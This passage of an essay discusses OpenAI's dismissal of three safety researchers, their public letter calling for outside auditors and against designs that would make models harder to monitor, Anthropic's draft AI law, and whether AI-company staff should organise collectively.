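OpenAI was entitled to decide whom to employ and to protect its designs. If the researchers shared secrets without permission, their good intentions did not release them from their promise of confidentiality. But if their account is right, they did what someone in their position ought to do. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with colleagues, a senior executive and a board member before sharing a version with an outsider. Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. A company that dismisses people for this kind of escalation loses much of its claim to other employees' cooperation.

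The procedure looks poor on either account. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling, and nobody asked them about a board memo that later featured in rumours. If they weren't told the charge, they couldn't answer it, and their answer might have corrected a mistake.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny leaking the design to a reporter. A leak would have been hard to defend because, although the danger was serious, Balesni was still discussing it with people who could act and had not exhausted the internal channels. Publicity might also have been counterproductive. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three point out that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Competitors who read that OpenAI has gained an advantage from a less readable design have a reason to try it themselves.

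They addressed that letter to the board's safety committee and two of OpenAI's advisory groups, and made it public on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation, to avoid designs that would make models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside experts. The last request would be worth granting whoever is right about the dismissals. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. If so, the company will make decisions with worse information, even if it had good grounds to dismiss all three.

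Some things did change, though not necessarily because of the letter. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model designs with them. Clear limits like these may keep an auditor from seeing something important, but they let an employee know in advance what she may say.

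### Staff who organise

Wiblin describes a dispute later in the year over a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a particular court that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and Amodei admitted the company could have handled the matter better.

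Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up against the draft, though he gives no example of one who had. They would have been free to do so. Executives may decide what a company lobbies for, and a member of the policy team may have to help draft the proposal, but a job contract doesn't take away an engineer's right to speak as a citizen. She could tell a legislator that she disagreed without revealing secrets, but only if she knew about the proposal.

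Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees who want more influence should organise instead of resigning one by one, and mentions the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which already helps them. American labour law protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions. Safety staffing and whistleblower protection might count as working conditions, but a model's design might not. In the essay's hypothetical example, staff at OpenAI refuse to build a model that is harder to monitor, and Altman replies that Anthropic will build it first. The staff could then ask their friends at Anthropic to refuse as well, which might be legally easier than an agreement between the companies.

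This would address the worry about acting alone better than a resignation does, since several people at two companies would have to agree before they could stop anything. But the law excludes supervisors and managers, so it might not protect the committee member, because she votes on releases.

Organised staff also have considerable power that nobody elected them to use. In 2023, OpenAI employees used it to bring Altman back, overruling the board that was supposed to protect the public. A union of researchers could press for safety or for higher bonuses, and opposing management would not by itself mean that it represented the people at risk. Its members would have a better case for stopping work if they published their evidence and asked for an outside review rather than control over releases.

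Some employees have asked for a share in decisions instead. In October, current and former Microsoft staff were circulating a letter that criticised the company's "speed-at-all-costs" approach to AI. Mint's *Microsoft buyouts* reports that they wanted employees to have a say in how the company builds and uses AI, and that they asked it to stop tying rewards and reprimands to how much staff use it. On 26 October, after the letter had begun circulating, Microsoft offered about 66,000 people money to leave voluntarily and gave them until 9 December to decide. Nothing suggests that the offer was a response to the letter. But if unhappy employees are the most likely to accept, fewer people will be left to object to the company's next decision, and those who leave will not be on record as having resigned in protest.
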